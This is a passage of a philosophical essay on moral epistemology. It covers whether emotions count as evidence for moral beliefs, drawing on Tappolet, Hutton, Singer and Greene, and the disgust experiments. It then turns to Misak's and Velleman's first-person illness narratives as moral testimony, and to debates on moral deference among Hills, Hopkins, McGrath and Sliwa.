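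Sinhababu imagines aliens who see every colour the other way round from us and who admire those among them who torture the young to death. He notes that we might say the aliens' beliefs about colour are true for them, but that it is much harder to say this of their belief that the torturers are good. If Tappolet is right, the aliens' admiration justifies that belief as long as they have no reason to distrust the feeling. She can accept this, because a justified belief may be false, as when someone takes a wax apple for a real one. But then a feeling gives a belief only weak justification until people have looked into where the feeling came from.

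### Feelings that need reasons of their own

Michael Brady argues in *Emotional Insight* (2014) that emotions do not justify beliefs in the way that perceptions do, because we ask people for their reasons for emotions but not for perceptions. If a woman is indignant about a colleague's promotion, we can ask her why, and she may answer that he took the credit for someone else's work, but nobody asks for her reasons for seeing his tie as red. If her reason for being indignant is good, it already supports the belief that the promotion was unjust, so her indignation seems to add nothing. If the reason is bad, her indignation can't make up for it.

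Hutton discusses a closely related argument, that every emotion starts from some earlier representation of its object and cannot justify anything which that representation does not already justify. The first of his two replies is that some emotions may not need an earlier representation. Someone can hate her own jealousy, for example, without first forming a belief about it. That may be true, but most moral feelings do need one, as indignation about a tax fraud requires believing a good deal about tax.

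The second reply, which Hutton takes from Robert Cowan, is more promising. An emotion may depend on a person's understanding of the facts and still give her further information about them. The facts available to the woman at the canal did not include the judgement that the teenagers were being cruel, and she may have had no principle for inferring it from them. Her horror could have led her to that judgement. It would be misleading if she had the facts wrong, but it would still add something to them.

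Once the woman can say that the teenagers were using the child's distress for fun, she can give this reason to somebody who felt nothing, without needing to mention her horror. Brady himself gives feelings a similar role, because he thinks they keep our attention on their object and make us look for the reasons that would justify them. A feeling therefore matters most as evidence before anyone has found the reasons, and it becomes weaker evidence if an honest search finds none. In *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, Hutton considers the idea that emotions can change how an act looks to a person, so that she sees it as wrong. He says that even then, whether the perception justifies her belief depends on the standing of the emotion behind it.

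White conceded that moral feelings often depend on the beliefs they are meant to test, and such feelings are not independent evidence. This objection doesn't apply to Fred's and Pius's feelings, which went against their beliefs, but it doesn't apply to the indignation of the man at the bus stop either.

### Feelings that fit an unjust order

An unjust society can train people to have feelings that seldom conflict with its rules. Where masters regard servants as inferior, a master feels indignant when a servant answers back, and the servant may feel ashamed of it. The servant's shame, like the contempt of the boy whose elders despised the people across the river, is poor evidence. The masters would have taught it to him whether or not he owed them any respect.

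Hutton accepts that this is a general problem. Every society is morally flawed to some degree, so probably nobody has emotions that are always fitting. Bad moods, hangovers and irritating noises make emotions even less fitting. If people always trusted their emotions, they would form many false beliefs, so they could not gain moral knowledge that way. Tappolet avoids this conclusion by denying that knowledge has to come from a reliable process. Hutton thinks it does, but he argues that a person can form beliefs reliably even though her emotions are unreliable.

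He compares two women, Amina and Saira, whose eyesight is accurate 99 per cent of the time by day but only half the time at night. Each has a thousand visual experiences, half of them at night. Amina believes all of them, so 745 of her 1,000 beliefs are true. Saira withholds judgement after dark, so she forms only 500 beliefs, of which 495 are true. Saira is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for Amina, because she knows when not to trust her eyes.

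In the moral case, the warning sign might be embarrassment at one's own indignation. Suppose 800 of a person's 1,000 moral emotions are fitting. She feels embarrassed about 200 of the 1,000, and 160 of those are unfitting. If she forms no belief when she is embarrassed, she is left with 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, so the proportion of true beliefs rises from 80 to 95 per cent. Hutton calculates that the proportion can rise to nearly 99 per cent if she also withholds judgement whenever she feels unsure.

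Hutton points out that the embarrassment in this example is no more reliable than the emotions, since each is wrong one time in five. But that comparison understates what the example assumes, which is that the person is embarrassed by 80 per cent of her unfitting emotions and only 5 per cent of her fitting ones. If she were equally likely to be embarrassed by either kind, withholding judgement when embarrassed would leave the proportion of true beliefs at 80 per cent.

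In an unjust society, discounting the emotions that embarrass us could even lower the share of our moral beliefs that are true. A master may be embarrassed by his occasional sympathy for a servant but not by his indignation. If all 200 of his embarrassments accompanied fitting emotions, he would have 600 true beliefs and 200 false ones, or 75 per cent true, compared with 80 per cent if he had believed every feeling. Hutton concedes that his method will not help people whose emotions are severely out of line with what is right.

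The method can do more when people compare feelings. If two people each have an independent 95 per cent chance of noticing that something is wrong with a given unfitting emotion, the chance that at least one will notice is 99.75 per cent. Two masters with the same upbringing would not be independent in this way, but a master and a servant might be if the servant could speak freely. Hutton also mentions the women's groups of the 1960s in which members shared and analysed their feelings. Such a group can help a woman who has blamed her discontent on a failing of her own, because she may hear the same discontent from others who do not share that failing.

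### Recoiling from the footbridge

Peter Singer and Joshua Greene think that some of our strongest moral feelings have morally irrelevant causes. They rely on two imaginary cases. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one. Most people think he may divert it. In the second, he can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people think he may not push him. In a 2001 brain-scanning study, Greene and colleagues found that dilemmas like the second engaged areas associated with emotion more strongly than dilemmas like the first did.

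Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) offers an evolutionary explanation of the feeling. For most of human history, people could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting or pushing, so they evolved to recoil from that kind of violence. They had no railway points, so they did not evolve a similar reaction to killing someone by switching them. This explanation can be used to argue against treating the feeling as evidence.

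1. People recoil from pushing the man because it is violence at close range.
2. Whether a killing happens at close range makes no difference to whether it is wrong.
3. So the recoil is a response to something morally irrelevant, and it is not evidence that pushing the man is wrong.

The first premise is a claim about psychology, and later experiments give it some support. Greene's group found that about twice as many people approved of sacrificing the man if the bystander used a switch to drop him through a trapdoor instead of pushing him. But a sizeable minority still disapproved of using the switch, and the use of muscle cannot explain their disapproval. They may have objected to using the man's body to stop the trolley, which happens in both versions.

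The philosopher Selim Berker points out that the second premise is a moral judgement, which no brain scan could establish. Most people will accept it, but probably because they compare cases and find that distance does not seem to matter. If so, Singer and Greene are using some moral reactions to discredit others. This is legitimate, just as it is when astronomers use some observations to explain others away. But their argument gives a reason to distrust a particular reaction, and does not show that feelings in general are worthless as evidence.

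Singer also gives a broader version of the argument, in which a feeling loses its authority because evolution explains it. He makes an exception for the thought that five deaths are worse than one, which he says does not seem to come from our evolutionary past. This exception is doubtful, because evolution may also help to explain why people care about deaths at all. Hutton leaves evolutionary arguments for another occasion. He admits that if there were compelling arguments for act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right only if it has the best results, everyone's moral emotions would probably be too misleading for his method to correct.

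### Experiments with disgust

Some psychologists have tried to produce the irrelevant cause themselves. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust on reading an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing and judged the wrongdoers more harshly when the story contained their word. Another story was about a student called Dan who chose discussion topics to interest both students and professors. Some participants whose version contained their word thought Dan was doing something wrong, though they could not say what.

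Simone Schnall and colleagues (2008) ran four experiments that induced disgust, using a foul smell in the first, then a filthy room, a disgusting memory and a film clip. They reported that each could make people's moral judgements harsher, though in the last three the effect depended on how much attention participants paid to their bodily sensations. Results like these suggested that people often mistake disgust at their surroundings for disgust at an act.

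In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available published and unpublished studies in a meta-analysis. On average, unrelated disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01, practically zero.

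The effect looked stronger in studies that used tastes and smells. Hutton relies on the result for smells, though he calls all such evidence provisional. The result for tastes has not replicated well. In a 2011 experiment with 57 participants, those who had taken a bitter drink made harsher moral judgements than the others. In a replication that Eric Ghelfi and colleagues published in 2020, 11 laboratories tested 1,137 participants and found no reliable effect. The replication did not test smells.

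The disgust experiments are therefore a weak reason to distrust moral feelings. If a filthy room makes almost no difference to people's verdicts, passing discomfort is a smaller problem than it once seemed. But the experimenters studied disgust that had nothing to do with the act being judged, so their results do not show whether disgust at the act itself is a good guide. The results also do not reduce the worry about the effects of upbringing.

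### Guilt after a sale

Suppose a woman shakes hands with a young couple on a price for her house. A week later, somebody else offers her ten thousand pounds more, and she accepts. She has always believed that either side may back out until both have signed a contract, and she would not have complained if the couple had backed out. That evening, she is surprised to feel guilty.

Her guilt clashes with her principle, and Hutton counts a clash with existing beliefs among the signs that a person should withhold judgement. If such a clash were a reason to dismiss a feeling, no feeling could ever correct a principle. Fred would have had to dismiss his horror at slavery, and Diane her misery in politics. But the woman can withhold judgement without dismissing her guilt, by neither concluding that she wronged the couple nor assuming that her principle is right. She then has several things to look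 into.

| What she can check | Her guilt is stronger evidence if | Her guilt is weaker evidence if |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | the couple had given up their flat because they trusted her | the couple had already bought another house |
| What the guilt is about | it concerns what she did to the couple | it concerns having money, which her parents taught her to find shameful |
| Whether it is really guilt | she feels she owes the couple an apology even if they end up with a nicer house | it is only pity, and it lifts when they find somewhere |
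| Her mood | it is still there when she is rested and calm | it came after a quarrel and has gone by morning |
| Changes to the case | it would be weaker if she had warned the couple that she might take a better offer | it would be the same whatever she had done |
| Her reasons | she finds one that she could give to someone who does not feel as she does | she searches honestly and finds none |
| Other people | people from other backgrounds, including some who have sold houses, react as she does | only people with her upbringing, or people who gain from her guilt, react as she does |

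Some of these checks matter more than others. If she finds that the couple had already bought another house, she loses most of her reason for thinking she harmed them. If the guilt turns out to be about having money, it may persist, but it no longer counts as evidence that she treated the couple badly. It is then like the indignation of the man at the bus stop, and feeling it for another month would add no evidence.

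Suppose instead that the guilt passes the checks, and that it would be much weaker if she had told the couple she was still open to offers. Then she is probably troubled by having let them rely on her word. She can still think that people may back out before they sign, but add that they may not do so once they have encouraged someone to make plans that depend on them. She can explain this exception to a friend who has never felt guilty about a sale. If the friend replies that everyone who buys a house knows the risk, the woman will need a better answer than that she felt guilty.

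## First-person accounts and what they can show

The woman who sold her house can examine her own guilt, but her friend knows only what she tells him about it. People learn much of what they know about moral matters this way, from somebody's story of what happened to her and what she made of it. Philosophers call such accounts moral testimony. In a 2008 article, Misak asks whether they can be evidence, given that people tell stories for all sorts of reasons and leave things out. She sets novels and plays aside and works mainly from two true stories of illness, David Velleman's and her own.

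### The smoker at dinner

Velleman was starting a year of chemotherapy for cancer when he gave a talk at another philosophy department. After dinner one of his hosts, cigarette in hand, explained that he had a right to choose whether to live and die as a smoker or to quit merely to survive. None of the hosts knew about the cancer, and several of them lit cigarettes too. In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, first published in 1999, Velleman says that his outrage surprised him and that ten years later he still regretted keeping quiet.

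Velleman already objected at the time that the smoker had forgotten his family. Velleman's own death would have deprived his sons of a father and his parents of a son, and he was never sure who would suffer most. But this did not explain his strongest feeling, that someone had insulted him. He compares it to what he would feel, as a Jew, on hearing anti-Semitic remarks about somebody else.

Velleman worked out the reason later. The smoker had talked as if enough pleasure could make up for an early death, so that only benefits and harms were at stake. But Velleman thinks that what is good for a person is worth caring about only if the person is worth caring about. The smoker was implicitly denying that he himself had that kind of value, and if he had none, neither did anyone else at the table. Velleman concludes that nobody may end his life simply because he isn't getting enough out of it.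 He does not conclude that assisted suicide is always wrong, and describes his position on the policy as "Not So Fast".

### A patient who passed the tests

In 1998 Misak spent almost a month in intensive care with a streptococcal infection and several failing organs. In *ICU Delirium and Cognitive Impairment*, she recalls that even after the worst was over she could not tell whether the nurses and doctors were trying to help her or kill her. She still talked her way off the ventilator and out of the unit before her doctors thought she should. On the ward she wished she were back in intensive care, but after a couple of days she talked her way out of the ward as well.

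The doctors were following the widely accepted principle that they should presume a patient is competent unless there is evidence that she isn't, and should treat a competent patient as a full member of the decision-making team even if they think she is choosing badly. Misak passed the tests of competence when she was in no state to decide. She therefore argues that doctors should drop the presumption for gravely ill patients and do what is best for them, even though the patients will find this highly paternalistic.

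Misak, a former patient writing about her treatment, argues against what she wanted at the time. To describe this, she borrows the philosopher Peter Goldie's distinction between the perspective of a participant in a story and that of its narrator. Velleman, by contrast, resents the same thing as narrator that he resented as a participant at the dinner.

Doctors can take a patient's words seriously without doing as he asks. If a drunk man insists that he is fine to drive, his friends should listen carefully, because the way he insists helps to show whether he is. Similarly, Misak's wishes while delirious are evidence of what the delirium was like, but not of what the doctors should have done.

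### What it was like and what to conclude

Misak distinguishes two kinds of report. One describes what something was like, as when she says that she wanted to make her own decisions or Velleman says that he resented his host. The other gives a moral insight that the narrator drew from the experience, for example that the doctors should not have let her decide. The two kinds test different beliefs, although the boundary between them is blurred, because a patient who says that a procedure was humiliating is already partly evaluating it.

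First-person accounts test our beliefs about other people's experience. The political philosopher Iris Young thought these beliefs are often wrong and that the people who hold them seldom notice. Oxford University Press' *Key Thinker* explains that she criticised Jürgen Habermas for focusing on reason and impartiality and neglecting what emotion and storytelling contribute to political debate. In a passage Misak quotes, Young says one side in a political dispute often assumes it knows what things are like for the others, or that the others are just like itself. She thinks hearing from the others helped to reform the laws on rape and sexual harassment.

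A legislator might believe, for example, that a woman who did not fight back cannot have been very frightened. If one woman tells him she was too frightened to move, and he has no reason to doubt her, his generalisation is false. He could not have found this out by imagining himself in her place, since he would have imagined himself fighting back. The teachers who think it fair to read out the marks may be making the same mistake if they picture themselves at the bottom of the list and assume a child would feel as they would.

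Few moral theorists object to this use of stories. Someone who judges acts by their consequences needs to know what the consequences are like for the people who suffer them, and someone who thinks we should respect people's aims needs to know what those aims are. Such reports can also lead directly to practical improvements. Misak's experience of leaving intensive care led her to suggest that hospitals make the move to the ward easier for patients.

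Moral insights are more controversial, because Misak thinks they can test moral principles. She calls them moral data, meaning that our theories must either accommodate them or explain them away. *How Experience Confronts Ethics* (2009) objects that analytic moral philosophers let facts inform how we apply a norm but never let them challenge the norm itself. If those philosophers were right, Misak's story could help doctors decide which patients are competent, but could not give them a reason to rethink how they should treat a patient who passes the tests.

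Misak thinks narrators are better placed than anyone else to say what their experience was like, although they can get even that wrong. They have no special authority over the moral conclusions they draw from it, and other people can dispute those. Velleman similarly thinks we should usually defer to a person about whether his life is good for him, but that his opinion on whether people have dignity counts for no more than anyone else's. So Velleman can't cite his own cancer as a reason for readers to agree with him about dignity. Whether anyone should accept a moral verdict on another person's word is a separate question.

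### Why counting is not enough

Both stories concern medicine, where many people now distrust stories. Evidence-based medicine is a movement to base treatment on systematic research, especially randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments at random. Misak says that its supporters accept reports of what an experience was like if a survey collects enough of them, but not a single story full of evaluation, because nobody can repeat it under controlled conditions.

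Suppose a hospital asks 500 former patients whether they wanted a say in their treatment, and 450 answer yes. The hospital has learned something important about its patients, but not whether the doctors should have given them what they wanted. Many of the 450 may have been in the same state as Misak when they wanted it. She gives the example of a survey in which most people who have had a life-saving procedure wish that the doctors had let them die. Doctors could not ignore this result, but they would still have to consider Velleman's argument that such a wish does not settle the matter.

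The hospital could instead ask whether the doctors ought to have overruled the patients, which is at least the right subject. But Misak thinks that counting the answers would still not settle the question, because moral deliberation is not meant to be a vote. She says that if no other patient ever reached a conclusion like hers, it would weaken her case but not refute it. Her conclusion might be a discovery, since the first person to discover something is always in the minority.

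Surveys are also limited to what their writers have already thought to ask about. If nobody had thought that a patient could pass the tests of competence while wondering whether the nurses meant to kill her, no questionnaire would have included a question about it. One story is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. Misak's proposal covers gravely ill patients in general, so she also needs data on frequency. Her original article on her delirium did draw on the medical literature about how common the condition is and how hard it is to test patients who have a tube in their throat.

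Misak's picture of evidence-based medicine is probably too narrow. Greenhalgh (1999), in *Narrative based medicine in an evidence based world*, quotes a well-known reply by David Sackett and colleagues, who said that it combines research with the expertise individual clinicians gain in practice. So its defenders recognise more than trials and surveys. But they are referring to the doctor's expertise, while Misak is asking doctors to learn from a patient's moral judgement.

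### How retelling changes a story

The usual objection to stories as evidence is that people change them. *Narratives of Space, Time, and Life* (Tversky, 2004) describes a study in which the psychologist Barbara Tversky and Elizabeth Marsh had students keep a record, over several weeks, of the stories they told about their own lives. The students admitted altering at least 61 per cent of these stories, but thought they had misrepresented what happened in only 42 per cent. They had left out important details in 36 per cent of the stories, exaggerated in 26 per cent, played something down in 25 per cent, and added something that never happened in 13 per cent.

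Students who told a story to entertain tended to exaggerate and add details, while those who told it to inform tended to leave things out and play them down. Philosophers' stories are meant to inform, so if Velleman's is inaccurate, he most likely left something out, perhaps a remark that made the smoker sound less smug.

People can also mislead themselves. Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, gave 75 students a story about a first week with two new roommates, each of whom did some likeable things and some annoying ones. A third of the students then wrote a letter to the housing office complaining about one roommate, a third wrote a letter recommending one to a fraternity or sorority, and the rest wrote down what they remembered about one. Twenty minutes later, they all tried to recall the original story. Those who had written a letter tended to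 remember more of the details that suited it, and sometimes credited the roommate they had written about with things the other had done. For example, some students who had complained about Michael remembered him spilling wine on the carpet, though David had spilled it.

The effects were fairly small. Students who wrote one-sided letters correctly recalled an average of 4.46 of the nine relevant things about the roommate they had discussed, compared with 3.87 about the other. Only the letters of complaint had a clear effect on this measure. The bias appeared again in three other experiments, one of which used a murder mystery. But the students had only read about the events, and had told the story once. The effect on someone who lay in the hospital bed herself might be weaker, because she has much more to remember, or stronger, because she has been telling the story for years.

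Misak takes some comfort from listeners not being naive, and notes that even four-year-olds do not believe everything they hear. Tversky's results are less comforting than Misak suggests. When other students recorded the stories they heard, they suspected alterations about as often as tellers admit to making them, but not of the same kinds. They suspected far more exaggeration than the tellers reported, so they probably missed many omissions. The men thought that 77 per cent of the stories had been altered, and the women 52 per cent. A story's purpose is a good clue to how its teller has changed it, but hardly any of the listeners used it. Tversky thinks the gist they take away may still be closer to the truth than the details are, but she says that this "needs substantiation".

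### Witnesses in court

Misak's better reply is that stories can be unreliable and still be useful, provided we can criticise them. She compares them to testimony in court, an analogy she takes from the philosopher Joseph Heath. If two drivers give contradictory accounts of a crash, the court assumes there is one correct account of what caused it and looks for an explanation of the conflict, such as a bad view of the road or a motive for lying. Psychologists have often shown that witnesses make mistakes, but courts still use them because there is often no other way to find out what happened.

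Misak thinks we treat moral disagreement in a similar way, though less strictly. If someone said that nobody is to blame for an oil spill because each person involved is blameless "from his perspective", we would wonder whether he had understood the question. Misak therefore rejects the respectful-sounding idea that my story is true for me and yours is true for you, so that neither of us can criticise the other. If her own conclusion were true only for her, doctors would have no reason to change what they do after reading it.

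She suggests many tests for a story. Some apply to any theory, such as whether it is coherent, whether it fits the other evidence and how much it explains. Others concern the narrator, who may be reliable on one subject but not another. A friend who exaggerates her children's talents may still give accurate directions to the station. We can also ask whether a narrator is boastful or bitter, whether ideology or nostalgia has influenced her, and whether she cares more about telling a good story than an accurate one. In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?* offers some experimental support for this last test, describing a study in which the retellings that a scorer found most entertaining also tended to be less accurate.

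We can also ask whether a narrator expects her experience to prove more than it can. Misak imagines a woman who claims that giving birth gave her a conclusive argument about whether the mind is separate from the body, which no experience could provide. Listeners have to examine themselves too, since jealousy of the narrator may be the only reason they find her story unconvincing.

Misak's own story does well on most of these tests. Years later she read the hospital's record of her stay, including the night when she tried to pull out her breathing tube. The staff wrote that she was psychotic, that her vital signs were plunging and, in capital letters, that she stopped when they told her she would die without the tube. The record confirms that she was delirious. It also suggests how such a patient might pass a test of competence, since even then she could understand a warning and act on it.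 Other patients have told similar stories. The journalist David Aaronovitch became delirious in intensive care after complications from a routine operation, and the BBC's *David Aaronovitch on the 'abject terror' of ICU psychosis* introduces his account.

Her motives are harder to be sure about. Her surprise at her own conclusion makes wishful thinking less likely, though we have only her word that she was surprised. But as Misak points out, a narrator may defend a heresy just to get attention, and philosophers have more to gain from a surprising conclusion than most people do.

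Listeners risk applying these tests more strictly to some people than to others. Many people with serious disabilities say that their lives go well, and others find this so hard to believe that they have called it a paradox. Bioethics Today's *Bioethics and the Power Asymmetry Contextualizing Experience* argues that starting from the assumption of a paradox directs extra scepticism at people whom the field already excludes. If listeners demand more proof from a disabled woman because her report surprises them, they make the mistake that Young described and protect the assumption that her report should have made them question.

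### Whether the tests reach the moral insight

Most of these tests concern the facts or the narrator's honesty. Even if Misak's story passes them all, another survivor could remember an equally bad delirium just as accurately, describe it just as honestly, and conclude that it would have been worse still if the doctors had ignored her. A court that has established how the crash happened can apply the law to decide who is liable, but the two women disagree about what the rule should be. *In the Literature* (2014), in the American Medical Association's journal of ethics, makes a similar point about doctors who listen to patients' stories. It finds the benefits for understanding patients straightforward, but says that things get "murkier" when doctors try to use the stories to make ethical decisions.

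Telling a story may also affect the teller's moral verdict without affecting the facts they remember. *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events* reports a study in which people told a story about a couple's conflict that deliberately played down one partner's responsibility and exaggerated the other's. The paper proposes that this influences the tellers' later judgement in two ways. They may remember the evidence in a biased way, and they may also rely on the gist of their story, whatever they remember. If so, Misak could recall every fact correctly and still have talked herself into her conclusion, and checking her account against the hospital's record would not reveal this. A partial check would be to give the same facts to people who have never told the story and see what they conclude.

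Misak does have tests for the insight itself. She considers a sadist who reports that his abuse did a great deal of good and gave him pleasure. He may be right about the pleasure, but we can reject the moral he draws by replying that he violated his victim's rights or caused far more harm than good. We can also ask whether an insight fits with other moral insights. These tests do apply to the moral conclusion, but the sadist's story then seems to matter very little, because we reject his conclusion by argument.

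The same worry applies to Velleman. If he had invented the smoker, his argument that people have a value that benefits can't outweigh would be as good or bad as it is now. The dinner did little more for the argument than give him the idea, but the smoker's defenders still have to explain Velleman's resentment. If nothing is at stake in a man's death except gains and losses, it is puzzling that his cheerful indifference to his own death should insult someone else. They can answer that Velleman was frightened and starting chemotherapy, and was likely to take offence at almost anything. This is plausible, and his feeling would be better evidence if healthy people who thought about the smoker's words felt insulted too.

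Misak's story provides more of the evidence in her case, but not all of it supports the same conclusion. It is strong evidence that a patient can pass the tests of competence while unfit to decide. *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy* (Walker 2008) supports this with a different argument, that the idea of autonomy common in medical ethics fails to identify choices that are not autonomous. But that possibility does not conflict with the principle that doctors should respect the decisions of competent patients, because if Misak was not competent, the principle did not give her the right to decide.

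Misak's story does count against the presumption that gravely ill patients are competent. This presumption is partly a moral matter, because it depends on whether it is worse to obey a patient who can't think clearly or to overrule one who can. Misak can tell us a good deal about the first mistake, because she left intensive care too soon and then went home with serious problems and nobody to help her. She can tell us much less about the second, because by her own account she was not thinking clearly. To compare the two mistakes, doctors would also need to hear from patients who understood their situation but could not get anyone to listen.

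## Accepting a moral view on someone else's word

Doctors who read Misak's story can take her word for it that she was afraid of her nurses, but it would be strange if they started overruling their patients only because she says they should. Similarly, suppose a new teacher at the school asks an older colleague when the reading of the marks starts and what it is like, and she answers, "Ten o'clock, and it's cruel." He can readily believe her about the time. But if he also comes to believe that the reading is cruel, and can support this only by saying that she told him, many people will feel that something has gone wrong.

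Philosophers use the term "moral deference" for accepting a moral conclusion because another person holds it, without seeing the reasons oneself. Andow's *Why don't we trust moral testimony?* (2019) quotes an example from Robert Howell, who imagines an app called Google Morals. Howell is happy to use his phone for directions to a restaurant, but he thinks there is something wrong with relying on it to learn whether he may eat the steak.

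### Reasons and credentials

Alison Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, shows how the oddity of accepting a moral view on someone else's word poses a problem for cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs. If a woman says that a higher sales tax would raise a certain sum, we check that she knows about tax and then believe her. If she says that a higher sales tax is morally wrong, we ask her why. Both remarks state a conclusion without giving reasons for it, which Hills calls pure testimony.

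1. Beliefs should respond to evidence.
2. Pure testimony from a reliable person is evidence.
3. Moral judgements should not respond to pure moral testimony, even from a reliable person.
4. So moral judgements are not beliefs.

The third premise still allows us to learn facts from other people and listen to their arguments. It applies even when they are better judges than we are, as they sometimes are. Hills thinks she often sets aside other people's moral verdicts because she should answer such questions for herself, whether or not the other person is likely to be right.

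The argument is awkward for Misak because its first premise is her own test for distinguishing beliefs from other attitudes. If we can rightly form moral judgements while ignoring a kind of evidence that should affect our beliefs, then by that test moral judgements look less like beliefs. If she rejects the third premise instead, she seems to be saying that the new teacher did nothing odd.

Hills does not accept the conclusion either. She suggests that some moral judgements are "uliefs", her term for states that, like beliefs, are true or false, but aim at understanding instead of knowledge. A ulief responds to facts, arguments and imagined cases, but not to bare verdicts. Misak could accept this up to a point, since the pupils' reports of dreading the reading would still count.

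However, we probably do not need a new state of mind such as the ulief. Hills cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which 65 per cent of the participants obeyed an experimenter's orders to give a screaming man what they thought were shocks of up to 450 volts. She suggests that they believed on the experimenter's authority that it was acceptable to continue, but formed the ulief, on hearing the screams, that it was wrong. We could equally say that they had conflicting evidence about a single question and were unsure what to believe. To show that moral judgements should ignore evidence like the experimenter's word, we would need to know what is wrong with relying on it.

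### Knowing that an act is wrong without understanding why

Hills's own explanation is that deference does not give people moral understanding. To understand why an act is wrong, a person must be able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to judge similar cases. The new teacher can't do this. If the head proposed pinning the marks to a door instead of reading them out, the teacher would have no idea whether that would be cruel too.

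Hills also thinks understanding matters for acting well. She imagines a man whose gravely ill friend asks for help to die. The man asks a wise priest what to do. If he trusts the priest's answer, he may know what is right and do it. But only the priest has responded to the reasons that make it right, so the man's action falls short of full moral worth. Kant made a similar contrast between two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. The man who trusts the priest has better motives than the self-interested shopkeeper, but he too fails to act for the reasons that make his action right.

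This shows that understanding would be better, but not that deferring is bad. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives us knowledge at best, but denies that we would understand more if we disregarded it. The new teacher can believe his colleague and then try to find out why she is right, as a pupil may look up the answer to a sum and work backwards. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further and argues that testimony can itself be a source of understanding when it is cooperative instead of deferential.

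In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate, Hills (2013) concedes much of this. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can never stop at one should not try to copy her. Similarly, a person with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell him what to do. Hills concludes that deference is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable.

### A norm against using what one knows

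Robert Hopkins thinks the problem comes from a rule about what people may do with moral knowledge. He rejects every version of the view that testimony can't pass on moral knowledge at all. One of Hills's examples helps explain why. A man who hears that a remark was unkind knows what this means, even if he can't see what was unkind about it, so it is hard to say why he couldn't learn that it was unkind from someone who can see it.

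Hopkins thinks opponents of deference have a stronger case if they grant that the hearer may gain knowledge but argue that a further norm forbids him to use it. The norm is that we must grasp the moral reasons behind a moral view for ourselves. Other norms work like this. For example, a juror may know from a reliable newspaper that the defendant has confessed, but she must still base her verdict on what she heard in court. Hopkins leaves open whether the moral norm exists.

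The moral norm is hard to justify. The rule for jurors protects defendants, because newspapers are often wrong and nobody can cross-examine them. But the moral norm would apply even when the adviser was reliable, so people who followed it would do wrong more often. If the head asks the new teacher to read out the marks tomorrow, and he ignores his colleague's advice because he has not yet worked it out for himself, the pupils will suffer. A defender could allow exceptions when a lot is at stake. But then the norm would amount to little more than the claim that it is better to understand, which Hills already holds.

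### Finding someone who knows better

In a 2011 paper, Sarah McGrath treated moral deference as a puzzle for moral realists, who think that there are moral facts to discover. If some of these facts are hard to see, we would expect some people to be better at seeing them, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than deferring to a geographer. Part of her explanation is that we can't tell who the moral experts are. We can check a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but we can check someone's answers to disputed moral questions only by reasoning about them ourselves. So we seldom have clear evidence that their judgement is better than ours. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a related explanation, that we are suspicious of moral deference because it resembles deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to know than we are.

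Paulina Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that a patient only needs reason to think that his doctor is right about his headache, and that nobody chooses a doctor by asking her for the cure for cancer. She adds that if we can't check moral judgements independently, we can't check our own either, so the lack of a check gives us no reason to prefer our own to someone else's. We also trust other people's eyesight, although we can check it only by using our own senses. In Sliwa's view, it can be enough to have seen a friend judge well before, or to have found her answers to some related questions sensible.

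This reply works well for people whose judgement is roughly sound, but less well for others. The shopkeeper who thinks she can see that certain customers are thieves will find a neighbour's answers sensible if he suspects the same people. Sliwa points out that even someone with terrible moral judgement can benefit from advice, because almost anyone he asks will judge better than he does, just as a colour-blind man can ask nearly anyone about colours. But the shopkeeper, unlike the colour-blind man, doesn't know that she needs help.

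### Advice about a wedding

Sliwa thinks that philosophers have made deference look strange by choosing strange cases. In one of her own cases, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's parents have offered to pay for less than half of it, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer, for more. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust. We can suppose they already know that Tom's parents wouldn't be upset and would happily pay, but still can't decide whether it is fair to ask. Most people would see nothing wrong with taking the friend's advice.

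There are two good reasons to take it. One is that the couple may be biased, since they will have to pay for whatever their parents don't. Thinking harder may not help, because they might find better excuses for the answer they want. Someone whose friends are teasing a new girl has the same problem when she wonders whether the teasing has become bullying. If she tries to allow for her loyalty, she may overreact to a harmless joke. The other reason is that some people are better at applying a particular moral concept, as an experienced doctor is better at reading an X-ray.

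Sliwa considers Hills's objection that someone who takes advice weighs it for herself, while someone who defers just believes what she hears. Sliwa answers that the difference is one of degree and has nothing to do with morality. Even a patient who trusts her doctor would think again if he recommended a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. And people often ask for moral advice because they need to stop thinking and decide.

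Sliwa must still explain why some cases of deference look bad. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. We are shocked that he needs to ask, but since he does, he had better phone. In another, which comes from Hills, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Rather than think about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Sliwa says the trouble here is that the question is controversial. If Eleanor had asked a different, equally sensible friend, she might have come to believe the opposite. The owner of a painting whose attribution to Monet is disputed would make the same mistake if he believed the first expert he met.

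These diagnoses are convincing, but they limit what Sliwa has defended. On her account, people should not rely on a trusted friend to settle disputed questions about abortion, eating meat, or whether doctors should overrule their patients. Deference is then most respectable when sensible people would mostly agree anyway and the person asking is biased or inexperienced.

### Peter and the would-be members

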